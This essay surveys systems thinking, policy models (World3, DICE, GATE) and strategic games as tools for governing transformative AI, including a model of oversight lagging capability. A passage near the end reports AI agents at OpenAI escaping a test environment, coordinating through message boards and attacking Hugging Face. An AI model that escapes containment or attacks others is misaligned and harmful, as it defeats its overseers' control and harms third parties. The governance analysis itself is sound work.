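# Strategic gaming and policy modelling as methods for designing the long-term governance of transformative AI

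## The problem these methods address

Systems thinking, policy modelling and strategic gaming are three families of methods for making decisions about a future that nobody can forecast reliably. Systems thinkers map how causes feed back on one another. Policy modellers compute what a policy would do under certain assumptions, and organisers of strategic games put people in the roles of governments or companies and study what they decide. Planners first used these techniques on other problems, including war and the environment. Researchers now also apply them to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of that field, lists abstract models and wargames, along with history and theory, as sources of lessons.

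Much of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects four earlier definitions and calls all of them somewhat ambiguous. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying how much change counts as radical. Transformative AI is often discussed alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, but it is defined by its effect on society rather than by what it can do. A system could transform the economy without being AGI, and an AGI that was never deployed might change society very little.

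Governing such a technology is a long-term problem even if it arrives soon, because early choices widen or narrow what people can do later. Once a company publishes the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that fix its behaviour, which anyone can then copy), no later government can recall them. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for decision-makers, describes problems of this general class as ones where people dispute the objectives, feedback comes late and mixed with the effects of other causes, and actions are hard to reverse.

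Policymakers also lack a precedent to calibrate on. Insurers can price fire cover using thousands of past fires, but the industrial revolution happened once and nobody governed it as a whole. Analogies are available, but different ones can support conflicting advice. In 1998 James Dewar, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, compared the internet with the printing press. He observed that the countries that gained most from the press had regulated it least, and concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons leads to nearly the opposite advice, and history alone cannot settle which comparison is right.

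The actors also respond to one another's decisions. If one government restricts its AI companies, the result depends largely on whether other governments follow its example or use the opening to get ahead, so the restriction has no fixed effect.

### Deep uncertainty

In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define long-term policy analysis as identifying, assessing and choosing among near-term actions that shape the options of later generations. The choice is about what to do now, and the far future matters only as a reason for preferring one action to another. Lempert and his colleagues cite the Western strategy of containing the Soviet Union as a success that took forty years and, by their own account, some luck. With AI, the "later generation" could be the officials who take over in five years, which is an odd use of the word, but the problem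 has the same structure.

The main obstacle is what Lempert and his co-authors call deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the right model of how the important factors affect one another
- the probabilities to attach to the uncertain quantities in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

It helps to see what this does to ordinary decision analysis. The textbook procedure takes each available action *a*, goes through the possible states of the world *s*, works out the outcome *f(a, s)* with a model, gives that outcome a value *u*, and weights the value by the probability *p(s)*. The best action is the one with the highest expected value:

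EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(f(a, s)), summed over all states s.

Each part of deep uncertainty removes one of the terms. There is no *f* without an agreed model and no *p* without agreed probabilities. For AI, the open question about the model is how much progress will speed up once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI systems. Even people who agree on both *f* and *p* may disagree about *u*, for instance about how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to get new medicines ten years sooner.

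Lempert and his co-authors concede that, where its assumptions hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a choice. Its defenders can also fairly argue that a single decision-maker has to act anyway, and that acting on no stated probability usually means acting on a hidden one. Lempert and his co-authors' objection concerns groups, in which interested parties know which assumptions favour which policies and will pick the probabilities that support the position they already hold. A treaty on AI needs the support of governments that do exactly this, and they may never agree on the single set of numbers the analysis starts from.

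### Why one predicted date is a poor basis for a plan

Forecasts from 2026 show the disagreement over *p*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had put AGI two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis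 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed experts in April and May on when a commercial system would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, the experts forecast when most members of their own panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, and the median date, assuming it does, was 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though only roughly, because the medians may come from different people.

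Different definitions therefore explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since a company could automate its own research long before a cheap system outdid nearly every lawyer and accountant. They don't explain all of it, because Lifland and his co-authors also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, while the same multiplication for the expert panel gives about 20% by 2039.

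It is also unclear whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress, as had AI experts, though by less. This is evidence against the late dates. But the AI Futures forecast leaned heavily on one report, in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version of that report leaves out some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI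 and Google use AI internally that real research work lags far behind the fast projections. He had little or no data from Anthropic, the subject of METR's estimate, so each side may be describing its own evidence correctly.

The forecasts also change. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November. Someone who had built a plan around the August forecast would have had to start again within three months.

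If a government takes eight years to create an international inspectorate for AI data centres and the 2027 forecast is right, the inspectors will arrive after the important events are over. If it instead relies entirely on a two-year emergency halt beginning in 2027 and the critical systems come in the 2040s, the halt will have lapsed long before, and the government may have used up the goodwill it needed for a second one. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the critical systems not arrive that year.

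Planning for the earliest plausible date is right for cheap precautions, but it works less well for expensive measures that someone must keep up for decades. The AI Futures group's forecast is also conditional on nobody slowing development on purpose. The date therefore depends on policy, and a government deciding whether to slow development cannot treat it as given. Lempert and his co-authors would ask which actions today serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than what the future will bring.

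### Three ways to work without a forecast

Systems thinking turns people's beliefs about how relevant factors affect one another into a map of feedback loops. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and either amplifies or dampens the first change. In an amplifying loop, more capable AI speeds up AI research, which makes AI more capable. A serious accident might start a dampening loop by leading governments to restrict development, which reduces the chance of another accident. The method suits questions such as "what could turn a slow increase in AI capability into a fast one, and what would hold it back?" It doesn't produce quantities, and a map that omits a causal link can look just as convincing as a complete one.

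A policy model adds the quantities. Its builder specifies a policy, assumptions about everything the decision-maker does not control, and the relationships between them, and the model calculates the consequences for the outcomes that matter. For example, a model could estimate how long a cap on computing power would delay a dangerous capability. In an invented case, the capability needs four more doublings of effective computing power, which is hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If hardware and efficiency each double every year, the capability arrives in two years without a cap and in four years with a cap that freezes hardware, a delay of two years. If efficiency instead doubles every six months, the capability arrives in sixteen months without the cap and twenty-four with it, a delay of only eight months. The model doesn't establish which rate is correct, but it shows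 that the case for the cap depends on how fast efficiency improves.

In a strategic game, the organisers supply a scenario, a set of roles and a way to decide the results of the players' moves. The players make the decisions, and the game produces a record of what they chose, what they believed at the time and how the others responded. Other actors' responses come from people, who can misread a signal or think of something the organisers had not, rather than from rules a modeller has to write in advance. This makes a game a reasonable way to explore what a government might do on hearing an unconfirmed report that a rival's leading company has automated its research. However, each run follows only one path, and different players might well have taken another.

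### Forecasts and written scenarios

These methods differ from forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is and can be scored once the outcome is known. Forecasting has improved a great deal. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. But the tournament's questions resolved within months, and the same article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not about 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is still far short of 2050. Longer-range attempts have a poor record. When T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked a panel of experts in 1964 about the year 2000, seven of the eight specific projections failed, including mining on the Moon, by the count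 in Lempert and his co-authors' study.

Policymakers also need to know what a policy would cause, which is harder to answer than whether an event will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates conditional forecasts (how likely is a crash if this party wins?) from causal ones (would its winning bring about a crash?). Governments might sign an AI safety treaty mainly after something has frightened them. Perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would then show more danger with a treaty than without one, and a reader could wrongly conclude that treaties are harmful. Building a policy model or a systems map at least requires writing down the causal claim so that others can challenge it, though the claim may still be false.

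A written scenario is a fixed story about how the future might go, so a reader cannot change a policy partway through and see what happens. Scenarios can contain forecasts that are checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked those in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's account of the years 2025 to 2027, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Scenarios can also prepare people. Shell reacted quickly when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a case. Planners who write several scenarios usually stop at three or four, and Lempert and his co-authors object that any such selection is arbitrary and provides no systematic way to compare policies. Game organisers often use a written scenario as the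 opening situation, and the players' decisions can then change the course of events.

### What a method is for

People run models and games for at least four purposes: to generate ideas, train participants, test a policy, or predict events. Evidence that a model or game works for one purpose may be no evidence that it works for another.

Games are easiest to justify as a way to generate ideas. If a game leads an official to notice that two agencies each expect the other to act, it has been useful even if its premise was implausible, because the official can check whether that is true. Games are harder to justify as training, because the organiser needs to know whether participants later perform better than similar people who did not take part, and enthusiastic feedback is not evidence of that.

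One credible run of a game or model is enough to show a way that a policy can fail, but showing that the policy is sound takes more evidence. An analyst has to test it against a wide range of futures and give some reason to trust the relationships that produced the results.

Modellers normally earn trust by repeatedly comparing their results with events, which Lempert and his co-authors say is by definition impossible for long-term policy. Waiting for the outcome would not fully solve this either. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* draws on research into outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even though the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the choice was careful or reckless. The paper proposes judging a decision beforehand, by the premises people used to justify it and the standards they applied to those premises. A model or a game can help with that by exposing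 an unstated premise, even when its picture of 2040 turns out to be wrong.

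## Systems thinking and simulation models of the whole world

### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath or the AI chips in the world's data centres. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. Chips, for example, arrive from factories and leave as they wear out. System dynamics, a style of simulation that Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), builds models from stocks, flows and the feedback between them. The computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, uses them to update the stocks, and repeats the calculation for the next time step.

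People often confuse stocks with flows. In *Understanding public complacency about climate change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) asked MIT graduate students to sketch the emissions path that would stop carbon dioxide from building up in the air. Most drew paths on which more carbon dioxide would still enter the air than leave it, as if the buildup would stop once emissions stopped rising. The same distinction applies to a government ban on the sale of AI chips, which cuts the flow of new chips but leaves those already sold in use for years.

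A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-replicating program, hit about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a Computer Emergency Response Team was officially announced five weeks later, but it began with four part-time workers, and a worldwide network of such teams took nearly two decades to grow. Anyone modelling the response to an AI incident has to choose between the five-week delay before the first team was announced and the nearly two-decade delay before a worldwide network existed.

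### A map of AI competition

A causal loop diagram consists of factors joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the first factor makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the second lower. To classify a loop, count its minus signs. An even number, including zero, makes the loop amplifying, and an odd number makes it dampening. A simple diagram of AI competition has at least four loops:

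- **Investment:** investment raises capability (+), capability raises expected profits (+), and expected profits attract investment (+). The loop amplifies.
- **Rivalry:** one company's capability raises its rivals' fear of falling behind (+). Their fear raises their investment (+) and so their capability (+), which frightens the first company into investing more (+). This also amplifies.
- **Regulation:** capability raises the number of serious incidents (+), incidents lead to regulation (+), and regulation lowers investment (−), which feeds capability (+). With one minus sign, the loop dampens.
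- **Lobbying:** fear of falling behind weakens regulation (−), because companies and officials warn of losing the race. Regulation would have held investment down (−), so investment, capability and fear all end up higher. Two minus signs make the loop amplifying.

One could add safety testing to a simulation model of the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts its testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. They all end up spending less on safety than they would like, and their positions in the race barely change.

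It is much easier to draw a causal arrow than to show that the effect exists. For the lobbying arrow, one anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation, but this is only one person's judgement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the link from fear to recklessness. However, its central findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, and the paper warns against reading the associations between one round and the next as causal.

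The diagram also doesn't show which loop will dominate. If rivalry doubles investment every year and regulation takes three years to follow an incident, investment will have grown eightfold before the first rule takes effect. If regulation takes only six months, the dampening loop might limit that growth. The arrows are the same in both cases, so the modeller needs estimates of growth rates and delays to distinguish them.

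### A worked example: the oversight gap

Let C be the capability of AI systems and G the capacity of governments and companies to oversee them, on a common scale where G = C means that overseers can check everything the systems do. Capability grows by a share g each year. Overseers look at the gap each year and close a share f of it by the next:

C(t+1) = (1 + g) × C(t)

G(t+1) = G(t) + f × (C(t) − G(t))

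Suppose both start at 100 and capability grows by 50% a year (g = 0.5). The table shows the first three years for slow overseers, who close 30% of the gap, and faster ones, who close 60%.

| Year | C | G if f = 0.3 | G/C | G if f = 0.6 | G/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 67% | 100 | 67% |
| 2 | 225 | 115 | 51% | 130 | 58% |
| 3 | 337.5 | 148 | 44% | 187 | 55% |

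To find where this leads, write r for G/C and divide the second equation by the first:

r(t+1) = [r(t) + f × (1 − r(t))] / (1 + g)

The ratio stops changing when r × (1 + g) = r + f × (1 − r), which gives r = f/(g + f). This is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, for the slow overseers and 0.6/1.1, or about 55%, for the faster ones. The starting ratio soon has little effect, because the distance from the final ratio is multiplied each year by (1 − f)/(1 + g), which is about 0.47 in the slow case.

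Closing part of the gap is a dampening loop, but the gap still grows. With slow overseers it goes from 50 to 110 to 189.5, and in the long run it grows as fast as capability does. Halving the growth rate to 25% has the same effect on the final ratio as doubling f, because the ratio depends only on the proportion between f and g. Even overseers who close the whole gap every year end up at two-thirds of capability, because they are closing last year's gap. To do better, they must react more than once a year or build capacity for systems that don't exist yet, and the second option again requires a forecast.

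The example leaves out nearly everything on the map of AI competition. Oversight doesn't affect capability, so there is no regulation loop, and a frightening incident doesn't make overseers work faster. The example also ignores that overseers could use AI themselves, which might make f rise with C. Because it represents oversight as a single number, it can't show people becoming good at checking a system's code while staying bad at noticing when it deceives them. The 55% ratio doesn't measure safety either, since half-complete oversight might prevent most disasters or almost none. The example does show that steady effort against exponential growth can settle at a permanent shortfall, which is easy to miss when each year's report lists real improvements.

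### World3 and The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jorgen Randers and William Behrens used the same technique, with far more equations, to model the whole world, and published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. Their model, World3, tracks population, fertility, mortality, food, services, industrial output, nonrenewable resources and pollution, as the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes. Industry reinvests part of its output and people have children, so capital and population both grow faster as they get larger. As the easily mined resources run out, extraction takes up more of the capital and leaves less to reinvest. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay. The economy can therefore grow well past what the planet can support before anything slows it, and then fall, a pattern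 the book calls overshoot and collapse.

*The Limits to Growth* ran its model under different assumptions. In the "standard run", which continues historical patterns, resource depletion ends growth. Doubling the resources postpones the collapse and makes pollution the cause. A run with very rapid technical progress does better, and a run in which people deliberately limit population and industrial output reaches a stable state. The report concluded from these runs that food, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply within the twenty-first century if humanity kept pursuing growth without regard for environmental damage.

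The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known attack in 1973. He was criticising World3's direct predecessor, the model in Forrester's book *World Dynamics*, but his objections also apply to World3. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes his complaint that Forrester made predictions for 130 years "without the scantest reference to economic theory or empirical data". Forrester predicted, for example, that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990, which it did not. When Nordhaus changed the assumptions about population, technology and the substitution of one resource for another, the results changed dramatically. Forrester had also left out the dampening loop that markets provide, in which scarcity raises prices and high prices make people look for substitutes.

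Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misused his own data. They said he had tested single equations, such as the one linking living standards to births, against figures from real countries where everything else varied too. They argued that the model did reproduce the pattern in the data when all its equations worked together. A later defender, writing on the website Resilience, argues that economists' training leads them to expect smooth change, whereas real systems sometimes crash. This is a fair warning about economists' models, but it doesn't supply the data that Nordhaus found missing from Forrester's. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus credited the MIT team with making explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. His review of the 1992 sequel was more conciliatory, according to *Slow steam, fat tails and a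 dismal theorem* (2014).

Researchers have since compared the scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner found that the data lay closest to the standard run, which ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with four scenarios in *Update to limits to growth* (2021) and found that the two best fits were now the run with doubled resources, which also ends in collapse, and the run with rapid technical progress, which ends in decline without collapse. Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). Their version still showed overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, with most peaks higher and a few years later.

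These matches confirm less than they seem to, because all the scenarios describe a growing world up to about the present and diverge only afterwards. For example, suppose one quantity grows exponentially at 2.85% a year, and another starts at the same size and speed but levels off at twenty times its starting value. They differ by less than 3% after thirty years, but after 150 years the exponential one is more than four times as large. Thirty years of data would give almost no reason to choose between them. The fit does show that World3 got the pace of growth roughly right, which most fifty-year projections don't, and it counts against critics who thought the model absurd from the start. But people care about the model's claim about the turning point, and if each recalibration moves the peak a few years later, the model becomes hard to refute.

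### DICE and the discount rate

Nordhaus went on to build a model of his own, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy). It is an integrated assessment model, meaning one that joins an economic model to a physical or technical one in order to compare policies. In each period it runs through a chain of calculations:

1. Output is Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ), where A is technology, K capital, L labour and γ capital's share of income.
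2. Emissions are E = (1 − μ) × σ × Y, where σ is the carbon released per unit of output and μ the share that climate policy removes, at a cost.
3. Temperature T depends on all the emissions so far.
4. Damages are a × T², as a share of output. With the constant *a* in the 2023 version, 3°C of warming costs about 3.1% of output, so 6°C would cost four times that, about 12.5%.
5. Whatever remains after damages and the cost of cutting emissions goes to consumption or to investment, which becomes the next period's capital.

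An imaginary planner then chooses investment and emission cuts to maximise total welfare, Σ β^t × U(C_t) × L_t. Here C_t is consumption per person in period t, U converts that consumption into welfare, and β, a number below one, gives later periods less weight. The model also yields the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, which governments can use to set a carbon tax.

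Most of that harm lies far in the future, so the answer depends heavily on how much a future loss counts today. Economists usually derive the discount rate r from the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + η × g. Here ρ is impatience, the rate at which a loss counts for less just because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, while Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2 at about the same time. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of 2.1% and Nordhaus's give 5.5%. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is then worth paying up to $125 today with Stern's values, and up to about $5 with Nordhaus's. The two could therefore recommend very different taxes even if they agreed on every physical fact.

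The case for a ρ near zero is that a person's suffering shouldn't matter less because they were born later. Those who prefer a higher value point out that people's saving and borrowing reveal impatience, and that a planner with almost no impatience would demand large sacrifices from today's poor for the sake of richer descendants. This is a dispute about values, so climate measurements can't resolve it. Oddly, the rule also implies that if AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, Stern's rate would rise to 4.1%, and avoiding the same $1,000 of damage would be worth only $18 today.

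The economist Robert Pindyck argues in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that integrated assessment models of climate change are "close to useless" for policy analysis and create an illusion of precision. He says that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, though it has a huge effect on the results, and that the damage formula has no theoretical or empirical foundation. The models also provide no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which he considers the most important part of the social cost of carbon.

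Pindyck's opponents answer that governments need some kind of model, and that analysts can attach probability distributions to the numbers they don't know. Pindyck (2017) rejects this in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, arguing that made-up distributions are no better founded than made-up single values. He concedes that the models are valuable for teaching and for analysing how climate and economy interact (quoted in *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018).

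Pindyck seems right about the headline numbers. But a government that refuses to put a value on carbon emissions in effect sets it at zero, which is also hard to defend. The models are also good for showing which inputs a disagreement depends on. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE and varies five of the model's inputs. The optimal carbon price depended most on the discount rate and the strength of climate damages, and much less on AI's own emissions. Someone debating the right carbon tax in an AI boom therefore has reason to discuss those two inputs before data centres.

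### Simulators that policymakers run themselves

C-ROADS and En-ROADS are system dynamics models that let users test emissions paths or policies rather than calculating an optimal policy for them. The non-profit Climate Interactive built them with researchers at MIT. In C-ROADS, the user enters an emissions path for each country or bloc, and the program shows the resulting temperature and sea level almost at once. En-ROADS covers the whole world and has sliders for policies such as a carbon price or subsidies for renewable energy. A user who expects a single measure to solve the problem can try it and see how little it changes the projected temperature.

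There is some evidence on how such simulations affect the people who use them. In an exercise called World Climate, participants play delegates to the United Nations climate negotiations, and organisers enter their pledges into C-ROADS, which calculates the resulting warming. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of more than 2,000 participants in eight countries, taken before and after the exercise. Participants' knowledge, sense of urgency, hope and stated intention to act all increased. The gains were as large among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets as among other Americans. Willingness to act rose among people who came to feel more urgency, but not among those who had only learned more.

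That last result casts doubt on the hope that a good simulator will persuade people by informing them. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the role-play. C-ROADS gives players trustworthy feedback because it rests on physics that nearly all climate scientists accept. A simulator of AI development would give feedback just as quickly, but participants might accept a modeller's guess as if it were equally well established.

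### GATE and other models of an AI economy

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released the most ambitious model of this kind, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). Its three modules form an amplifying loop.

The AI development module turns money into effective computing power, or effective compute, which research raises by improving chips and algorithms. For example, the growth rate of software efficiency S is θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is spending on software research, and θ and λ set how much that spending yields. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of human work tasks that AI can do. It also lets a developer replace some training with more computing when the system is used. In one of the paper's examples, a hundredfold increase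 in computing per task makes a system perform as if it had ten times as much training. The production module combines AI labour with people, capital and natural resources to produce output, part of which pays for more compute.

Users can change inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of building chip factories quickly, the compute needed to automate everything, and how easily displaced workers find other tasks. They can also add policies such as a hardware tax or a cap on the size of training runs. As in DICE, an imaginary planner then chooses the investments that maximise people's welfare from consumption over time.

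Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level at the time, and that growth during automation is two to twenty times the usual 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found growth above 20% a year in the default run with only 30% of tasks automated.

GATE treats tasks as complements, so the slowest ones hold back the rest, but a rough calculation shows that this bottleneck isn't strong enough to prevent a boom when ρ, the parameter that sets its strength, is −0.65. If AI does 30% of tasks at almost no cost and the displaced workers spread over the other 70%, the standard formula for combining tasks implies that total labour input rises to about 2.5 times its original level. Over five years, that amounts to 20% a year, although output would grow by less unless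 capital kept up. If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, labour input rises to only about 1.7 times its original level.

The default run of Epoch's model has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Epoch's researchers Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The figure astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast on the economics of AI. The run also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate. Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results less extreme with three optional additions: investors who doubt that full automation is possible, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers who don't move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth still reached 12% once AI could do 40% of tasks. They take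 this as a reason to be less confident that explosive growth is impossible, but admit that they can't fully explain why the model's investment figure is so much higher than the real one.

One explanation is that investors are making an enormous mistake. Another, which Potlogea and Ho also raise, is that the model is wrong about something investors can see. The paper and the announcement list several possible flaws. GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task, and it ignores data shortages and the need for robots to do physical work. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model includes no technical progress outside AI, and it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software rapidly without a boom in the whole economy. Epoch AI states that the outputs are conditional on the assumptions and are not its forecasts, and advises users to treat them as qualitative.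 It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the true optimum, so anyone who gets a surprising result should change the inputs slightly and check whether the result holds.

For governance, GATE's biggest limitation is its planner. A single benevolent decision-maker runs the world economy, so the model has no rival companies, no fear of falling behind, and none of the feedback loops that worried people on the map of AI competition. Game-theoretic race models do include rivals. GATE's planner also faces no risk that AI causes a catastrophe, though some economists have modelled that risk. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Charles Jones that weighs faster growth against the danger of extinction, and one by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best when the harms are uncertain. In a model like Jones's, much depends again on η. If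 extra consumption quickly loses its value, a rich society gains little from a boom and would be foolish to risk extinction for one.

Ye and her co-authors chose much lower growth for their version of DICE. In their cautious case, AI resembles earlier information technology and growth settles at 2.1% a year. In their ambitious case, it resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the cautious case and 0.8°C in the ambitious one. The damage cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the cautious case and about a quarter in the ambitious one, but less than 4% in either case under the best carbon tax. Strict climate policy also raises the most profitable level of AI investment, because AI capital earns a better return in a less damaged economy. These comparisons are useful, but the results depend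 more on the choice between the two cases than on the other AI assumptions, and that choice is an input to the model. The model also includes no harm from AI except through the climate.

Other recent models are narrower in scope. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach particular milestones, such as fully automating coding. It puts that milestone three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because the group now expects a weaker feedback loop before then, in which AI speeds up AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI and takes its inputs from that group's worked example, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper clearly labels these figures as a scenario, not estimates,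 but the model turns them into values such as an "initial diffusion share" of 81.49%. Pindyck's complaint about illusory precision applies to a reader who sees only that number.

Lawmakers have hardly used such models. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) observes that the European Union developed its AI Act through consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis, without simulating how companies would adapt to it. The paper calls questions such as where companies would move to escape the rules "answerable through simulation", which is optimistic given how far GATE's investment figures are from reality. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) claims more modestly that simulation can reveal a rule's side effects before anyone adopts it, even when it can't predict their size.

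### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

All these models work with aggregates, such as world output or average capability, but a disaster may come from the way particular parts interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties together make serious accidents nearly unavoidable, and *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes his definitions. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another outside the intended sequence. The other is tight coupling, in which parts have no slack or buffer between them, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department rarely disables another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents" because they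 follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply the argument to AI systems, which they consider already highly complex and becoming more so. Automation can hide the problem for a while. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) points out that people can get by without understanding a complicated control system while it is working normally. But when the system enters a state the automation can't handle, the extra complexity makes recovery harder, as in the crash of Air France flight 447.

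The Foundation for American Innovation's article puts the events of July 2026 in this category. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment, coordinated through message boards and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible. Perrow thought that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies, but the article argues that society may reasonably prefer to accept occasional accidents and learn from them, as it did after the Morris worm. This argument is persuasive for accidents people can recover from, but the article itself doubts that there are another two decades to build a response.

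Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control have also challenged Perrow's theory, because people there run complex, tightly coupled operations with few disasters. These researchers credit training, redundancy and a habit of reporting small errors. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, so it is easy to see them wherever an accident has already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly says that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment has to explain which interactions they mean.

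Systems safety, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson, offers a way to do that. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses the discipline's central observation that accidents can happen even when no component fails. For example, a model may pass its tests and a human reviewer may follow every instruction, yet the reviewer may have only thirty seconds per case and no authority to stop the system. Leveson's method, STAMP, treats such accidents as failures of control. The analyst maps who controls whom, from the legislature down to the software, and checks whether each controller receives the information it needs and can act on it in time. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applied this approach to an algorithmic system called Avola, starting from the algorithm's description in a public register, so that outsiders and people affected by the system could see how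 it and its oversight fit together.

Such a map often suggests loosening the coupling. If an AI agent can change the settings of ten thousand servers in a second, the company could make it change ten first and wait an hour before changing the rest. Delay weakened the overseers in the worked example because they were the slow ones, but here it slows the system, which gives a person time to notice a fault while it affects only ten machines.

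## Mathematical models of an AI race

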